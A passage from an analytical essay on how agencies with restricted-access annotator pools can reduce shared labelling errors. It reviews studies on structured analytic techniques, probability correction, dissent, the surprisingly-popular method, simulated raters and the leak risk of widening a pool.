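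Real intelligence problems are messier than this one, but Dhami and colleagues argue that a technique that fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to do better on a messy one. That seems right for weighing evidence, but less convincing for the technique's other purpose, getting analysts to think of more hypotheses, because the researchers supplied all four.

There is weak evidence that structured techniques broaden what analysts consider. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* reviewed a limited sample of intelligence publications and found that the minority that used such techniques covered a broader range of outcomes, but the analysts who chose to use them may already have been more open-minded. Agencies still use these techniques, and *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus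 and Gistaro, 2026) proposes adding forecasting methods to them instead of replacing them.

For a restricted pool, the base-rate result is the most worrying part of the trial. The untrained analysts split almost evenly over whether to use the population shares, while 22 of the 25 trained ones left them out. A procedure that everyone has to follow can lead everyone to make the same error. If annotators rated prompts with a checklist that ignored how rarely users ask about weapons, they could all overestimate the danger together. Structured techniques are easy to adopt under access rules, because trainers can teach them inside the agency. They are probably most useful when a few people draw up the guidelines and need a longer list of possibilities.

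### Correcting and averaging probabilities

After the main task, the same 50 analysts gave a probability for each tribe. The four figures should have added up to 100%, but the total averaged 154% in the untrained group and 177% in the trained group. The researchers corrected each analyst's figures by the smallest change that brought the total to 100%. For example, answers of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% would each drop by 5 points. The correction cut the average error from 23 percentage points to 15, and averaging all 50 corrected sets cut it to 9. Averaging the sets from a small group of analysts achieved most of this further improvement.

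The 61% reduction in error was from a poor starting point. An analyst who knew nothing and answered 25% for every tribe would have missed by 13.5 points, less than the typical analyst did after correction. One who copied the population shares from the question would have missed by 9.5, about the same as all 50 analysts together. The researchers found that averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount. Averaging the analysts' answers did capture some real knowledge, because larger groups of analysts ranked the tribes more accurately, while larger sets of random numbers did not.

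An agency could use this correction on classified material now, because it requires no outsiders or known correct answers. It works only when annotators give probabilities for a complete set of options, such as bomber, transport plane or decoy. If the object is a decoy and the list omits decoys, the corrected probabilities will still add up to 100% but exclude the right answer.

### Dissent and independent judgment

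Groups often fail to use what their members know. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. In most groups, the researchers divided the information so that the best candidate stood out only when members pooled it. They also varied which candidates the members preferred before the discussion.

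| Before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and nobody preferred the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and someone preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for like-minded groups, and brought up 71% of the available information instead of 54%. One like-minded group exchanged no information and stopped talking once its members found that their preferences matched.

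The benefit of disagreement in groups where no member is correct is less certain than the others. It barely reached statistical significance, and when Stasser and Titus ran a similar test in 1985, groups with conflicting views did no better than groups that agreed (12% correct against 24%). The effect also depends on people knowing different things. If cleared annotators have all read the same files, arguing longer would bring out little new information.

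A manager who can't find a real dissenter may appoint someone to play one. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment that compared the two kinds of dissent. Participants discussed a compensation case with people whose arguments the experimenters had scripted. One of these people argued for a higher payment, using the same words each time, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

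*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) describes an earlier comparison of this kind, in which the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of further support for their original view. Its own experiment tried three versions of the role, and sincere dissent produced more and better solutions than any of them. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) found much the same among 201 employees and managers. Groups with a real dissenting minority were less likely than groups with an appointed critic to look only for information that supported their favourite option.

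Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews in which appointed critics improved group decisions. An appointed critic is also the cheapest option for a secure office, because the critic already has a clearance. But a critic with the same training as everyone else will tend to raise the objections that training covered. A real dissenter usually has to come from outside the group, which brings back the problem of access.

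Having annotators submit their labels before they see anyone else's takes almost no extra effort. They can then exchange evidence and label the item again, while the project keeps both labels. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* notes that combining independent forecasts substantially improved accuracy in a political forecasting tournament. In the hiring experiment, however, 93% of the like-minded groups chose wrongly even though their members had formed their preferences individually. Independent labelling preserves the disagreements that already exist in a pool but doesn't add new ones.

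### The surprisingly popular answer

A majority vote discards a dissenter's answer even when it is right. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a method that can recover such answers. Each person answers the question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The organisers then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. IARPA was one of the funders, according to Princeton Engineering.

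The five annotators from the earlier example show how it works. An image contains a decoy, and only the annotator who once worked with decoys recognises it. She knows that her experience is unusual, so she predicts that 20% of the panel, meaning only herself, will answer "decoy". Her four colleagues answer "real" and each predict that 5% will say "decoy". The average prediction is

$$\frac{20 + 4 \times 5}{5} = 8\%$$

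20% said "decoy", more than predicted, so that is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct. Dawid–Skene would have given the same woman less weight than her colleagues.

The predictions also help to separate knowledge from carelessness. Suppose the aircraft is real, but one of the five annotators mistakes it for an obvious decoy and predicts that 90% will agree with her. If the other four each predict that 5% will say "decoy", the average prediction is $(90 + 4 \times 5)/5 = 22\%$. This is more than the 20% who said "decoy", so the majority's answer stands.

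The method fails if nobody in the pool recognises the decoy. All five annotators then answer "real", but each predicts that 5% of answers will be "decoy". "Real" is therefore more popular than predicted, and the organisers accept it with added confidence. The method also fails if an annotator has learned a false rule for spotting decoys and believes that few colleagues know it. Her answers and predictions will look exactly like the real expert's, so the method will replace a correct label with a wrong one. Prelec and colleagues proved that the method selects the best answer under certain assumptions about voters, but a small pool with its own shared, untested beliefs may not meet them.

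The "surprisingly popular" method has produced small gains at best in trials on future events. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) compared it with a majority vote in three preregistered studies, reported in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*

| Forecasts | Forecasters | Majority vote correct | Surprisingly popular answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
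| 216 American football games | All students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| | Top fifth on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 110 US election races | All crowdworkers | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| | High scorers on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| | Self-declared experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| 465 basketball games | Mostly fans and gamblers | 65.9% | 67.3% |

Among the groups with tested knowledge, counting the basketball sample as one of them, the method got 12.5 more forecasts right than the vote did, out of 791 (ties counted as half). That gain of 1.6 percentage points could easily be luck. Among people who merely called themselves experts, the method did worse than the vote. Sports results may also be a poor test, because there is often no informed minority that knows who will win. A decoy that one annotator has seen before is closer to the factual questions the method was designed for.

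The method requires almost no extra access, since the same people answer one more question per item. That question could still double the time spent on a simple label, so a project might use the method only for disputed items. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) suggests another way to save time. For AI models, it uses many past answers to estimate how one model's answer predicts another's, and these estimates replace the predictions. A project with thousands of old labels could try making such estimates for its annotators.

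### Predicting and simulating absent raters

A model might predict how outsiders would have labelled restricted items that they can't see. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, built such a system for offensive comments. One model predicts which group a comment targets. Another predicts how a particular person would rate the comment, based on its text, the person's demographic details and a short survey about their experiences online. Together, the two models estimate how members of the targeted group would rate the comment, even if those members are a small minority of the annotators.

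A model given only the text missed individual ratings by an average of 0.88 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Adding the demographic details and the survey reduced this error to 0.69, a 22% improvement. Predictions of how much annotators would disagree improved by 33%, and predictions of the targeted group's average rating improved by 22%. The survey alone helped about as much as the demographic details alone. This matters for a secure workforce, which may not want its members' religion or sexuality in a training file.

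The system had learned from real people in the groups it predicted. An agency could copy this by having outsiders label proxy items and training a model on their labels. It could then run the model on restricted items inside a secure network, so nobody new would see anything secret. For example, Arabic speakers with family abroad could label public posts as threats or jokes, and the model could flag intercepted messages on which those speakers would probably disagree with the cleared linguists.

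The predictions would be least reliable where the restricted items differ most from the public ones, and the agency couldn't check those predictions without showing the messages to the people it had excluded. The predictions are better used to choose messages for a second look than to replace labels.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested a simpler alternative to recruiting outside annotators, which is to tell a language model to answer as one. The study used 23 models and 7,210 texts that 971 people had rated for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness. Without such instructions, the models' ratings best matched those of white and college-educated people. Telling a model to judge as a member of a particular group tended to move its ratings closer to the real ratings of majority groups and further from those of minority groups. The effect was strongest for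 offensiveness, and combining two traits, such as race and gender, made the harm worse.

One of their examples shows how a profile can lead a model to overstate agreement within a group. Four women rated a comment about laws on women's bodies. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one chose the most offensive rating. A large Llama model told to judge as a woman gave an 84% probability to "not offensive at all" and almost none to the top two ratings. Four people are too few to represent women, but their ratings were much more divided than the model's prediction.

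Sarumi and colleagues saw the same loss of variety when they had a smaller Llama model play the six people who labelled the Brexit tweets. Agreement was 0.35 among the real annotators, where 1 is perfect, and 0.55 to 0.81 among the simulated ones, depending on the instructions and how much randomness the researchers allowed. One simulated Muslim migrant's labels most resembled those of two people on the Western panel. The instructions may explain part of the mismatch, since in a prompt printed in the paper, the researchers asked the model whether a tweet expresses hate "towards Brexit" rather than whether it is hate speech.

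Simulating outsiders with a model is the cheapest remedy under access rules, but it is the least supported by evidence. If a simulated panel agreed with the cleared annotators, a manager could mistake that for independent confirmation. Models also seem least accurate at simulating the groups that a restricted pool is most likely to lack.

### Who pays for a wider pool

Of these remedies, only widening the pool can add knowledge the pool doesn't have, but it is also the one that access rules make difficult. Each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. How much breadth the agency gains depends on whom it adds.

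Suppose ten cleared annotators' errors have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, and each annotator has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking something in a given year. The table compares adding 20 similar people with adding two whose errors are unrelated to everyone else's, using a plain average of all the raters' scores.

| Pool | Effective number of raters | Chance of a leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
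| Ten similar annotators | 2.7 | 1.0% |
| Thirty similar annotators | 3.1 | 3.0% |
| Ten similar annotators and two different ones | 3.7 | 1.2% |

The two newcomers add more than twice as much as the 20 recruits, for about a tenth of the extra risk. Even if the newcomers' errors were typically twice as large, the mixed pool would be worth 3.2. The leak rate is invented, and real outsiders will share some errors with the pool. Still, the comparison suggests that an agency that can grant only a few clearances should give them to people unlike its current staff, which the guidelines on foreign ties discourage.

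This approach is limited by expertise, because outsiders without it add mostly noise. Seed questions are one way to test for expertise before granting access. The approach also takes up experts' time, since a cleared physicist who explains the guidelines to newcomers or builds proxies has less time for the restricted items.

For hazardous knowledge, a project could show each outside biologist 20 scattered items instead of the whole set, which would limit what any one of them could learn. But they would also lack context, and some of their disagreements with the pool would come from that. Most people cannot legally view images of child abuse, and those who are allowed to can be harmed by it. The realistic choice there is between using more organisations with legal permission, in several countries if possible, and giving the people already doing the work more rest and rotation.

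The costs fall on different people, which may explain why agencies tend to keep pools narrow.

| Choice | Main cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Have outsiders label proxy items | Staff time, and hints about what the real items contain | The agency, and the public if the hints help an attacker |
| Clear a few people with different backgrounds | Slow vetting and some risk of a leak | Applicants who wait and disclose their private lives, and people whom a leak would expose |
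| Show outsiders scattered or redacted items | Less accurate labels because of missing context | The developer, who has to work out which disagreements are real |
| Keep the pool as it is | Shared errors that nobody finds | Users wrongly blocked or flagged, people near a misidentified target, and the public if a real threat gets through |

An official who approves wider access may lose their career over a leak that can be traced to a specific person and date. The harm from a narrow pool falls mostly on people outside the agency, who may never learn that a label caused it. A paired-panel study would give officials at least one number to weigh against the risk of a leak.
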